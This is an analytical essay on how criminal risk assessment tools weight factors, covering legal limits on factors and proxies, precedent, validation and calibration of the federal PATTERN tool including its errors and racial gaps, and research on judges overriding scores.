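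Legislatures can also exclude a factor that predicts well, or require one. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* that New Jersey requires recommendations for pretrial release not to discriminate by race, ethnicity, gender or socio-economic status. They read this as a ban on using gender in the formula, which would fix its legal weight at zero however much it improved the forecast. A New York statute, by contrast, requires risk assessments of sex offenders to consider the offender's age at the first sex offence. The statute does not say how much weight this factor should get, and fitting the weight to data is a reasonable way to set it.

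### What past decisions can settle

Where a statute lists factors without assigning them weights, past decisions are evidence of what the law requires, and in a system of precedent they are also part of the law. This is the strongest reason for fitting a model to judges' past decisions.

However, some past decisions are better evidence than others. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists bias and later changes in statutes, case law and social values among the problems for models that predict rulings. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds the ranking of courts. In England and Wales, Supreme Court decisions bind the courts below, while decisions of the roughly 170 county courts do not bind other courts. Later courts need not follow a decision that a higher court has overruled, or one whose judges overlooked a binding precedent. A standard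 fitting procedure counts all these decisions equally unless someone removes or reweights them.

Decisions can also contradict one another. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which the plaintiff wins one case, then loses a second despite having more factors in favour and fewer against. Fitting a model to both decisions would produce a compromise between them, but a lawyer would want to know which court decided each case and when.

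The philosopher John Horty explains precedent without using numbers. In his account (Horty, 2025), a court that decides a case ranks one set of reasons above another, and later courts must reach decisions consistent with the existing rankings. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as gradually building a shared priority order among reasons, rather than writing and rewriting rules.

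*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives exact definitions of two models of precedent. In the *result model*, a decision shows that all the factors on the winning side together outweigh all the factors on the losing side. In the *reason model*, it shows that the factors the court gave as its reason outweigh all the factors on the losing side. In both models, a new case must come out the same way if it contains all the factors that prevailed before and any opposing factors are ones they have already outweighed.

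Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two trade-secret cases. In both, the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders, which favored the defendant. In the first case, the defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff, who had taken security measures. The plaintiff won because of the deception, so deception outweighs availability and disclosure together. In the second case, the defendant had bribed an employee. The defendant won because of the disclosure, so disclosure outweighs bribery.

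Now suppose that somebody wants a points table that agrees with both precedents. Many would do. Here are two, with invented weights:

| Factor | Favours | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | plaintiff | 5 | 6 |
| Security measures | plaintiff | 2 | 1 |
| Bribery | plaintiff | 1 | 1 |
| Obtainable elsewhere | defendant | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosed to outsiders | defendant | 2 | 4 |

Both tables are consistent with the rankings. Deception alone outweighs availability plus disclosure by 5 to 3 in Table A and by 6 to 5 in Table B, and disclosure outweighs bribery in both. In a new case with deception and security measures against availability elsewhere, the plaintiff wins under both tables, as the first precedent requires.

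Tables A and B give different outcomes for a case with bribery and security measures on one side and disclosure on the other. The plaintiff wins by 3 to 2 in Table A and loses by 2 to 4 in Table B. On Horty's account this case is open, because neither precedent ranks bribery and security measures together against disclosure. A court would have to decide it and give a reason. A computer fitting weights to the two precedents would also produce an outcome for this case, but that outcome would depend on some technical preference, such as keeping the numbers small.

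More precedents would narrow the choice, and with several hundred consistent ones the remaining tables might disagree only about unusual cases. But sometimes no points table fits. For example, a court might hold in one case that bribery outweighs availability elsewhere, and in another that deception outweighs disclosure. In a third case with all four factors, it might find for the defendant, because information that is both available elsewhere and disclosed is hardly a secret. The three decisions are consistent on Horty's model, but no table with one fixed weight per factor can produce them all. If bribery has more points than availability and deception has more than disclosure, the plaintiff's total in the third case must be higher. The analysts would have to know to add an extra weight for the combination.

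Weights fitted to factors and results also leave out the court's reasoning. Bench-Capon discusses *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The plaintiff had a unique product and had taken security measures, but others could easily duplicate the recipe. The plaintiff won, and the court weighed the ease of duplication against the evidence of secrecy without mentioning uniqueness. Bench-Capon concludes that, on the reason model, security measures outweigh ease of duplication on their own. The result model, which like the fitted weights uses just the factors and the outcome, supports only the weaker conclusion that security measures and uniqueness together outweigh it.

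Another advantage of a shared weight is that it treats like cases alike. The Supreme Court held in *F.S. Royster Guano Co. v. Virginia* (1920) that equal protection requires similar treatment for people in similar circumstances. If every judge in the county uses the same points, two defendants with the same entries get the same score whoever hears the case. This consistency is a benefit even though a wrong weight will then be wrong for everyone.

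Equal treatment still leaves open who counts as alike. Nguyen and colleagues link the *Royster* principle to a technical standard called individual fairness, under which the difference between two people's results may not exceed the difference between their situations. To apply this standard, someone has to supply a measure of how different two situations are. James and Carl are similar in predicted violence but very different in blame. So equal treatment cannot justify a set of weights without a prior view of which differences matter in law and how much.

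### Whether risk tools change the idea of sentencing

Many critics point out that developers build value judgments into algorithms. In *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* (2022), Dasha Pruss makes the broader objection that risk tools also change how people think about the field in which they use them, an effect she calls domain distortion. She argues that using risk tools in criminal punishment presupposes legal formalism, roughly the view that correct decisions follow from applying rules to facts. She says it also blurs the line between assessing liability (whether the defendant committed the offence) and sentencing (what should happen to someone who did).

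The point about formalism seems too strong for advisory tools. A judge can treat a score as a forecast, much like a doctor's report, and still believe that sentencing is a matter of judgment. The point also applies to weights that aren't learned, since the federal criminal history table is just as mechanical and a commission chose its points. The worry about distortion is more persuasive in a concrete form, such as the conflation of risk with character that Stevenson and Slobogin describe. A judge who starts from "high risk" may come to treat the forecast as the main issue and a young defendant's reduced blame as a reason for an exception, while the law may rank them the other way round. Whether judges really think like this is an empirical question that the conceptual argument cannot settle.

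### Forbidden factors and their proxies

The law sometimes bars a factor altogether. Nguyen and colleagues found a consensus that race should not be an input to tools that predict reoffending. Constitutional doctrine also disfavors the use of race. A government that treats people differently by race must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. The test is looser for gender, and for age the government needs only a rational connection to a legitimate interest.

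The legal sources disagree on gender and age. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved of COMPAS's use of gender because it promotes accuracy. If women reoffend less than men with the same record, a formula that leaves gender out will overstate the risk for women. Regulations in Pennsylvania and California include both age and gender among the risk factors, while regulations in Illinois and Oregon include neither.

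The word "discriminate" adds to the confusion. An Illinois statute requires the state's risk tool not to discriminate by race, gender, education, socio-economic status or neighbourhood. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a rule about differences in results between groups, but interpret New Jersey's very similar wording as a rule about which inputs the formula uses. The two rules can conflict, because a formula without gender may still give men and women different average scores, and a developer who wants to equalise those averages may have to use gender.

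Nguyen and colleagues also cite *Flores v. Stanford*, a New York parole case, as an implicit stance against using age. People serving life sentences for crimes they committed as children sued the parole board, and in 2021 the court let an expert inspect data behind COMPAS to help them show that it penalizes young offenders for their youth. That order did not decide whether age may be used. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022) suggests that high scores were not the main obstacle for at least two of the men. Carlos Flores, by then in his fifties, had low scores in every category, but the board still refused him release in 2017. Lawrence Bartley's panel acknowledged his low overall score and refused him too. Youth may still count against such prisoners in the violence score, because its inputs include age at first adjudication, which never changes however much a person matures.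 Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford* page lists the case as ongoing.

Leaving a forbidden factor out of the formula does not remove its influence, because other factors can act as proxies. The standard example is the ZIP code, which often correlates with race. California requires figures on its pretrial tools' risk levels by ZIP code as well as by race, which makes such effects easier to spot. The Dutch probation tool OxRec uses neighbourhood and income, which raise the same problem. Employment can also act as a proxy for age. The LSI-R, another risk tool, includes employment but does not list age among its inputs.

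Banning every proxy is impractical because almost any useful factor correlates with race, gender or age to some degree. Prior arrests, for example, may partly reflect where police patrol, but a court can also learn something about the defendant from them. Analysts can reduce the problem when they fit the model. In the county's bail formula, dropping employment and refitting raised the weight on youth from 0.6 to about 0.79. The analysts could instead fit the model with employment included, then set employment to 0.5 for every defendant when calculating scores. This adds −0.25 to every score and leaves the weight on youth at 0.6.

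The drawback is a less accurate forecast. Among defendants under 23 with no missed court date, about 26.2 per cent will miss court, but this formula estimates their risk at 24.0 per cent. For older defendants it gives 14.8 per cent when the true figure is 13.8. The county would also have to keep collecting employment data to fit the formula, although nobody could use the data in a decision.

Which formula is better depends on why the law forbids the factor. If the aim is only to stop officials from holding unemployment against a defendant, the refitted formula is enough, since it gives the same score to two people who differ only in whether they have a job. If the aim is also to keep young people from getting worse scores because unemployment is high in their age group, the county needs the other formula and has to accept its errors.

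## What validating a weight involves

Before the county uses either version of its bail formula, somebody has to *validate* the weights, which means checking that they are fit for use. Some statutes require validation by name. The First Step Act of 2018, for example, orders the attorney general every year to "review, validate, and release publicly" the risk assessment system for federal prisoners. The word covers at least four checks, and a tool can pass some and fail others.

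| Check | Question | Who can make it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does the program use the intended weights? | A programmer or auditor | The approved weights, the code, and test cases worked out by hand |
| Prediction | Do the scores predict the target? | A statistician | Scores and outcomes for people whose records did not shape the weights |
| Population | Do they still predict it for these people, in this period? | A statistician who knows the local records | Recent outcomes, broken down by group |
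| Law | May each factor count this much? | A lawyer, and in the end a court or legislature | The statute, its purpose, and a reason for each weight |

Validating a weight takes skills that barely overlap. Anyone careful can check that the 3 in Ana's score matches the 3 in the approved table. Whether the bail statute lets a missed court date count for 3 is a legal question, which a statistician cannot answer even with perfect data.

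The *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), written for the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, lists the Act's requirements for each annual review. These include a statistical validation, a search for unwarranted disparities between groups, and an evaluation of whether the tool relies on factors that can change in prison. The list does not mention the software, where the first reviewers found mistakes.

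### AUC and calibration

Suppose the county's formula gives 20 defendants one of two ratings, and the county then waits to see who misses court.

| Rating | Defendants | Missed court | Rating after adding 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 35% |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 75% |

*Calibration* is the match between predicted and observed rates. The original ratings are perfectly calibrated, since 2 in 10 is 20 per cent and 6 in 10 is 60 per cent.

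The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a person who had the predicted outcome scored higher than one who did not, with a tie counting as half. Eight defendants missed court and twelve did not, which makes 96 pairs with one person from each group. The person who missed court has the higher rating in 48 pairs and the lower rating in 8, and the other 40 are ties. The AUC is therefore (48 + 20) / 96, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than random and 1 is a perfect ranking.

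Suppose a programming mistake adds 15 percentage points to every rating. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.71, but the formula predicts that 35 per cent of a group will miss court when only 20 per cent do. If the county orders weekly reporting for everyone above 25 per cent, all ten people in that group have to report, although eight of them would have come to court anyway.

Good calibration is not enough either. A 40 per cent rating for all 20 defendants would be perfectly calibrated, because 8 of the 20 missed court. But the AUC would be 0.5, because identical ratings cannot distinguish the defendants who missed court from those who appeared.

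### PATTERN and what its scores decide

The federal prison tool is called PATTERN, short for Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Three consultants built it in 2019 under a statutory deadline of 210 days, part of which they lost to a government shutdown. They produced four points tables using boosted regression, which fits a model in many rounds and drops factors that do not help it predict. Men and women each have a general table, which predicts any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years (excluding most traffic offences), and a violence table, which predicts rearrest for violence.

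The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) lists the current points. One example is a 25-year-old man with a high school diploma, three criminal history points and an untreated drug problem. His offence was not violent, he has no record of violence or escape, and he has stayed out of trouble in prison. On the general table he gets 35 points for his age and 8 for his criminal history, and loses 2 for the diploma. His total of 41 makes him medium risk, because the low category ends at 39. He is low risk on the violence table, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons uses whichever level is higher. A parenting course would take 3 points off his general score and make him low risk.

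The line between low and medium risk matters most. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days in which they take part in programmes. Those at minimum or low risk earn 15 if their risk does not rise over two assessments in a row. According to GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's auditors, medium- and high-risk prisoners must also petition the warden before the Bureau will apply their credits. In *Tinsley v. Carter*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, Ivoree Tinsley challenged the Bureau's practice of withholding credits because of a PATTERN score.

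A low score does not guarantee an earlier move out of prison. GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Achieve Financial and Other Benefits of Moving Individuals* (2026) found that the Bureau had not applied all of the time people had earned towards halfway houses and home confinement in 21,190 of the 29,934 cases reviewed.

### Mistakes in the software and the data

In August 2020, the Institute hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to review PATTERN. They compared the developers' code with the tables that prison staff were using (version 1.2) and found that three sets of points and one cut-off did not match. On the women's violence table, for example, criminal history could add 20 points, although the developers' analysis had allowed at most 10. The Bureau had to reassess 1,745 people.

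This error did not show in the published AUCs for version 1.2, which ranged from 0.77 to 0.79, because the developers had calculated them with the correct weights rather than the ones the prisons were using.

Hester and Labrecque also found mistakes in the data behind the weights. The developers had counted every day of work in the federal prison industries as a separate completed work programme, and counted joining other programmes as completing them. They had measured age on the day of release, while staff measure it on the day of assessment. When the reviewers corrected the data and refitted the model, 37 of the 60 weights changed. Of the 130,669 people then in custody, 14,170 would have moved to a different risk level, and 5,478 of them would have crossed the line between low and medium.

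The National Institute of Justice first reported that the Bureau would reassess all 14,170 prisoners. It later corrected this to the 1,745 affected by the copying errors, because the attorney general had not approved the new weights. The Bureau therefore kept using weights derived from miscoded data until version 1.3 replaced them in April 2022, more than a year later. The Institute reported that the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn credits, since the pandemic was keeping prisoners out of programmes anyway.

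Correct weights can still produce wrong scores if the entries are wrong. Staff originally filled in PATTERN by hand. When analysts recalculated the results by computer, more than 20 per cent of people in custody had a different risk level from the one staff had recorded, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021, but at least one mismatch remained. According to the 2024 review, the Bureau treats people on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes as enrolled, although the developers did not. The difference is worth 1 point for men and 3 for women on the general tables.

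Software errors can go unnoticed for years, as they did in the Dutch tool OxRec. But they are the easiest kind of error to settle, because reviewers can compare the program with an approved table.

### How well version 1.3 predicts

Hester and Labrecque calculated the weights of version 1.3 from 150,592 people released between 2009 and 2013, and tested them on people released from 2014 to 2017. (Release years are US fiscal years, which begin in October.) The AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.79 for the last assessment before release, and from 0.71 to 0.76 for the assessment on arrival. So a randomly chosen released prisoner who reoffended has a higher final score than a randomly chosen one who did not a little more than three times in four.

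PATTERN's scores are points, not probabilities, so the reviewers looked at how often people at each risk level reoffended. Across the three groups of releases, the rates on the men's general table were 10 to 11 per cent at minimum risk, 30 to 31 at low, 52 to 54 at medium and 74 to 75 at high. This consistency is good evidence that the levels meant much the same thing from year to year.

The violence tables show why an AUC should be reported with other figures. The men's table had an AUC of about 0.77, yet only about 30 per cent of the men it placed at medium or high risk were rearrested for violence within three years. Only about 5 per cent of all the women were rearrested for violence, so calling every woman low risk would have been right about 95 per cent of the time. Among the women the table rated minimum or low risk, 96 per cent avoided such an arrest, which is only slightly higher.

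A good AUC for the total score is also weak evidence that any single weight is correct. On the men's violence table, the fitted weight for the number of incident reports was 0.001. The developers' method rounds weights this small up to 0.01 to keep the factor in the table, so each step on that factor counts about ten times as much as it would with the fitted weight.

The two researchers who rebuilt the weights also validated them. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) have since published *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* in an academic journal, where other specialists can examine it. A test by people who had no part in version 1.3 would be stronger evidence.

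### Who chose the cut-offs

The First Step Act requires four risk levels, but people had to decide where each begins. The developers described their cut-offs as multiples of the average reoffending rate, with high risk starting at about one and a half times the average. Hester and Labrecque noticed that these multiples changed between versions while the share of prisoners at each level stayed about the same, and inferred that the shares had determined the multiples. For version 1.3, they chose cut-offs that reproduced the shares the attorney general had already approved.

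In April 2022, the attorney general changed the proposed cut-offs, raising the top of the low category on the men's general table from 32 points to 39. The 25-year-old who finished his parenting course has 38 points, so he would have been medium risk under the proposal and is low risk under the final version. Raising this cut-off by 7 points has the same effect on who counts as low risk as taking 7 points off every man's score, and neither would change the AUC.

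It does change who bears the mistakes. The figures below are for the men's general table, with the proposed cut-offs applied to men released in 2017 and the final cut-offs to men released in 2019.

| | Proposed cut-offs | Final cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Men at minimum or low risk | 43% | 52% |
| Non-reoffenders rated medium or high | 36% | 29% |
| Reoffenders rated minimum or low | 20% | 30% |

The two groups of men had nearly the same average score, 35.8 and 36.6, so the cut-offs probably explain most of the difference. Fewer men who would not have reoffended now lose credits, and more men who will reoffend earn them at the higher rate. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which was for the attorney general to judge.

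### Newer prisoners and racial differences

The newest review, from 2024, covers 40,293 people released in 2019 and reports AUCs from 0.745 to 0.776, slightly lower than before. In January 2026, GAO still listed it as the latest revalidation and version 1.3 as the latest version. GAO concluded that the department had met its duty to validate the tool every year, though the reports came out in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. In September 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a First Step Act Office that will oversee the calculation of credits, but did not mention PATTERN in the announcement.

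Over the same years, the general table for men became less accurate in a way that barely affects the AUC. The reviewers compared Black and white men with the same score and estimated how much less likely the Black men were to reoffend.

| Year of release | AUC, all men | Black men compared with white men on the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 0.784 | 0.5 points less likely (could be chance) |
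| 2016 | 0.790 | 2.1 points less likely |
| 2017 | 0.789 | 3.0 points less likely |
| 2019 | 0.775 | 6.6 points less likely |

This is a failure of calibration between groups. A Black man and a white man who both score 41 get the same treatment, although Black men with that score are on average lower risk. Among women released in 2019, the corresponding gap was 7.9 points. The averages can also understate the gap at the cutoffs between risk levels, where it matters most. Among women released in 2014–15 who scored 35, then the proposed start of medium risk, about 54 per cent of white women and about 44 per cent of Black women reoffended.

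The errors differ in direction. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score, so the table underestimates their risk. The men's violence table underestimates Black men's risk by about 5 points. The National Institute of Justice calls these differences its leading concern about PATTERN.

Other measures of fairness give different results. Among men released in 2019 who did not reoffend, the general table had rated 41 per cent of Black men and 19 per cent of white men as medium or high risk. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can equalise both these error rates and the reoffending rates within each risk level, so someone has to decide which equality matters in law.

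Part of the problem may be that PATTERN predicts arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime. In 2023, the Bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect data on reconvictions, which PATTERN could predict instead. GAO reported in 2026 that it was too soon to tell whether this would work.

The population check also has a gap, because everyone in these samples left prison before the Bureau began using PATTERN in January 2020. Researchers calculated their scores afterwards from old records. The next review was due to cover the first people staff scored while they were still in prison. If prisoners now take courses because the courses lower their scores, a completed course may no longer predict what it did in 2013.

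### Whether the law allows these weights

The Justice Department made one round of changes for reasons other than accuracy. After publishing the first version in July 2019, it held listening sessions and took public comments. It then removed age at first arrest and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily, two factors that commenters believed worsened racial disparities. It also added the time since a prisoner's last incident report, so that good behaviour would count sooner, and gave credit for more kinds of treatment. The AUC fell by 0.01 for each general table and did not change for the violence tables. The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) describes the aim as making the Act's benefits widely available without compromising predictive reliability. A loss of 0.01 is easy to justify if the removed factors were legally doubtful, but the AUC does not measure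 whether they were.

The weight on age raises a harder legal question, because the Act calls for an assessment based on "indicators of progress and of regression" that can reasonably be expected to change in prison. GAO classes 11 of PATTERN's 15 factors as changeable, but that count doesn't establish compliance because it leaves out the factors' weights. On the men's general table, age and criminal history can add 75 of the maximum 109 points, while completing eleven or more programmes subtracts only 12.

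Men's general scores fell by 7.5 points on average between their first and last assessments, and about a third of that drop came from getting older. On the violence table, aging accounted for nearly half of the drop. It is doubtful that getting older in prison is "progress" in the sense the Act intends. If it is not, age may carry too much legal weight, however well it predicts. A court would have to settle this by interpreting the statute. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia rejected an argument that a prisoner's challenge involving PATTERN had come too early, so prisoners can at least bring such disputes before a judge.

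Fixing one failed check can create a problem under another. The reviewers calculated that, to equalise the women's general table across groups for the 2014–15 releases, the Bureau would have to subtract 6.1 points from every Black woman's score and add 15.9 to every Native American woman's. That would improve calibration but make race an input to the formula, which constitutional doctrine strongly disfavours.

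### Is a validated tool a justified one?

Supporters of risk tools sometimes move directly from validation to justification. Applied to PATTERN, the argument runs:

1. PATTERN is validated, which means that its scores predict reoffending well.
2. If a tool predicts reoffending well, officials are justified in using it to decide who earns extra credits.
3. So officials are justified in using PATTERN to decide this.

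The evidence for the premise about prediction is good, apart from the racial differences. The premise about justification is false as it stands. Version 1.2 predicted well on paper while the prisons were using different weights, and a version that used race might predict even better but be unlawful. Requiring a tool to pass all four checks could repair the argument, but an AUC of 0.79 would then support only one part of the argument.

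Defenders of risk tools reasonably reply that nobody validates unaided human judgment. When a case manager decides from experience that a prisoner is dangerous, no one publishes an AUC for the manager's judgments or tests them for racial bias every year. PATTERN's flaws are known largely because its weights are written down and Congress ordered a review. Where researchers have been able to compare people with risk tools, as in the New York bail study, people have not always done well.

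This reply defeats the argument that officials should go back to unaided judgment because PATTERN makes mistakes. Critics who make that argument need evidence that officials would make fewer. Staff and computer results differed for more than 20 per cent of prisoners, but this is weak evidence for either side because the staff were adding up PATTERN's points, not making their own forecasts.

The reply is weaker as a defence of particular weights, because the lack of testing of case managers does not show that age should be worth 35 points. A mistaken weight also affects every prisoner scored with that table, while one case manager's mistaken belief affects a single caseload. The Bureau could test how the scores compare with human judgment by asking case managers to write down a percentage for each prisoner before they see the score, waiting three years, and calculating the AUC and calibration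 of both the percentages and the scores.

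## Overriding the score in a single case

Even good weights will produce the wrong score for some people. American states have generally made risk tools advisory, as Garrett and Monahan point out in *Judging Risk* (2020). An *override* is a human decision that departs from the model's result in one case and leaves the weights unchanged. Officials can also correct a wrong entry or change a weight. The case of Ana, who has 3 points for a missed court date, shows how these three actions differ.

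| What the official does | Effect on Ana | Next defendant with a missed date |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the entry, because a clerk confused Ana with someone else | Her score falls to 0 | Still gets 3 points |
| Overrides the score, because Ana was in hospital that day | Her score stays at 3, but she goes home without conditions | Still gets 3 points |
| Cuts the weight of a missed date from 3 to 2 | Her score falls to 2, which is low risk | Gets 2 points |

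Only changing the weight affects later cases. The judge may not need an override, depending on how the county defines a missed date. If the definition excludes medical absences, Ana's hospital stay makes the entry wrong, and a clerk can fix it. If the definition counts every absence, the entry is correct and only an override will help her.

When judges repeatedly depart from a tool in the same way, they probably disagree with one of its weights or cut-offs. Garrett and Monahan cite a journalist's 2016 report on more than 1,500 bail cases in Chicago, where judges went against a new risk tool 85 per cent of the time. For people charged with possessing a gun, judges set bail in 98 per cent of cases, while the tool recommended it in about 5 per cent. Either the tool gave gun charges too little weight or the judges gave them too much. Hundreds of separate overrides cannot establish which, and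 they leave the formula unchanged.

### What a real power to override requires

A judge may be legally free to depart from a score but poorly equipped to do so without knowing how each factor contributed. All of Ana's points come from the missed date, so a good explanation for it removes the only reason for calling her medium risk. Ben's 3 points come from his youth and a pending charge, so no such explanation would apply to them. A judge who sees only "medium risk" cannot tell the two cases apart, and might treat Ben's youth as an extra reason for caution although the score already includes it.

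The judge also needs relevant information that the model lacks. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish the recorded facts that a tool uses, such as age and charges, from relevant facts outside its data, such as a defendant's remorse. Judges also react to noise, which includes a defendant's demeanour and their own fatigue. An override based on remorse might improve a forecast, but one caused by fatigue could do so only by luck.

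Explaining an override also takes time, though how much varies widely between courts. One Virginia judge told Garrett and Monahan that explaining a refusal to follow the state's risk tool would take 3 to 10 minutes per sentencing. In the 2016 fiscal year, judges there refused an alternative sentence to 1,963 offenders whom the tool rated low risk, an average of about 12 for each of the state's 161 circuit judges. Explaining those refusals would have taken the average judge about 37 minutes to two hours a year. Bail courts have far more cases. In *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2018), a federal appeals court declined to require written reasons from a Texas county because this would have meant 50,000 opinions a year.

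The authority to override a score is of little use if the judge has no other sentence to order. In a survey by Garrett and Monahan, seven in ten responding Virginia judges called the local alternatives to prison, such as drug treatment, less than adequate. One said it took thirteen weeks to get a first appointment with the local mental health service.

Finally, officials must not face worse consequences for departing from the score than for following it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges who face partisan elections, found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Soon afterwards their decisions returned to normal, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. The judges probably feared what voters would think if they released someone the tool had recommended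 detaining, since the tool is unlikely to have become more convincing for only a few weeks.

### When overriding improves accuracy

Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no answer in 100 cases and a judge overrides it in 22. Because there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right one with a wrong one. If the tool was wrong in w of the 22 cases, the judge gains w right answers and loses 22 − w, a net change of 2w − 22 right answers. So overriding improves accuracy only if the tool was wrong in more than 11 of the 22 cases.

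Improving accuracy by overriding the score is hard, because a useful tool is right more often than it is wrong. Suppose it is right in 70 of 100 cases. A judge who overrode 22 cases at random would correct about 6.6 errors and create about 15.4 new ones, leaving about 61 right answers instead of 70. To break even, the judge would have to choose cases in which the tool is wrong half the time, although it is wrong in only 30 per cent of cases overall.

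The threshold of 11 assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The county's officials had earlier judged a missed hearing to be three times as bad as a needless order to report weekly. If all 22 overrides spare defendants that order, each correct one avoids a needless order and each mistaken one leads to a missed hearing, so at least 17 must be correct. If all 22 impose an order the tool did not recommend, only 6 must be correct.

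Nobody can directly count the tool's errors, because defendants in jail have no chance to miss court. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, and the better field studies differ mainly in how they address it.

The sums also cover only the forecast. If a sentencing judge gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence because young people are less to blame, both the tool's forecast of reoffending and the judge's override may be right.

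### Judges and the Virginia risk tool

Virginia has used a points table, the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, statewide since 2002. Its legislature wanted to divert a quarter of the lowest-risk drug and property offenders who were heading for prison. Officials fill in the table only for people for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend prison or jail. Those who score below a cut-off are recommended for an alternative sentence, but the judge can reject that recommendation without giving a reason. For everyone else, the guidelines' term stands. Garrett and Monahan obtained the state's records for the 2016 fiscal year.

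| | Rated low risk | Rated higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative sentence | 1,433 (42.2%) | 941 (23.4%) |
| No alternative sentence | 1,963 (57.8%) | 3,079 (76.6%) |

Judges departed from the tool in 2,904 of 7,416 cases, or 39 per cent, if an alternative sentence for a higher-risk offender also counts as a departure. One judge gave alternatives to 7 per cent of low-risk offenders, and another to 85 per cent. Places with more treatment available also used more alternatives to jail, so some of this variation did not reflect judges' views of the tool. Nearly half of the low-risk offenders who got an alternative went to jail instead of prison, so an "alternative" could also be fairly severe.

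Garrett and Monahan surveyed the state's circuit judges in the winter of 2017–18, and 85 of the 161 replied. Eight in ten respondents thought the risk of reoffending should affect these sentences. About half relied equally on the tool and on their own experience, while about a third relied mainly on experience. One judge, who paid little attention to the worksheets, added, "I also don't go to psychics." The state's training for new judges devoted two slides to the tool.

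These records show how often judges departed but not whether they were right to. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the adoption of the same tool and found that judges changed their sentences in response to it, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Their data are old, covering tens of thousands of felony convictions from 2000 to 2004, according to the Washington Informer, a newspaper that reported on an earlier version of the paper. In that version, from 2019, they found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

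Judges departed from the score most systematically for young defendants, often giving them lenient sentences despite a high predicted risk. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges had aims other than preventing crime. The tool adds so many points for youth that judges had a large increase in the score to offset.

Judges often set aside the high scores of young people, but not often enough to cancel the effect of the points for youth. After the state adopted the tool, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences grew 12 per cent longer relative to those of older defendants. This is a problem for the argument that a doubtful weight is acceptable because judges can correct for it.

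Race also helped to predict when judges departed from the tool's advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the study, Black defendants got longer sentences than that advice implied, which suggests that some overrides reflected bias. A judge who can override the score because a defendant is young can also override it for reasons that the law forbids.

### A recommendation has an effect of its own in Kentucky

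Kentucky's bail judges at first received a risk score without a recommendation. From March 2011 to July 2013, the score ranged from 0 to 24 points, with moderate risk starting at 6 and high risk at 14, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides?*. In June 2011, judges also began to receive a recommendation of leniency, but only in cases below a cut-off, according to *Algorithmic Help* (2023) in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous.

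This change made it possible to separate the effect of advice from the effect of information, because judges had already been seeing the scores and defendants one point apart on either side of the cut-off pose almost the same risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests in a 2025 version of the paper that a recommendation reduces the consequences a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it. If this explanation is right, judges may follow a recommendation without trusting the weights behind it.

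The statewide effect did not last. Garrett and Monahan describe a separate analysis by Megan Stevenson of over 1.5 million Kentucky cases from 2009 to 2016. Release rates rose sharply in 2011 and rose again when the state adopted the PSA in 2013, but each time they soon began to fall as judges went back to their old habits. By 2015 the rates were lower than before the 2011 reform.

### Which judges override well

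Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested overrides in an American city's bail decisions, using data that begin in October 2016. They dealt with the missing outcomes by using the random assignment of cases to judges. Because judges see similar groups of defendants but release different shares of them, the stricter judges' cases can be compared with those of more lenient colleagues.

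Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The arithmetic above shows how much random overriding can reduce accuracy. The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The successful judges seem to have made better use of facts outside the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a charge of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study covered 62 judges and the successful tenth is only about six people.

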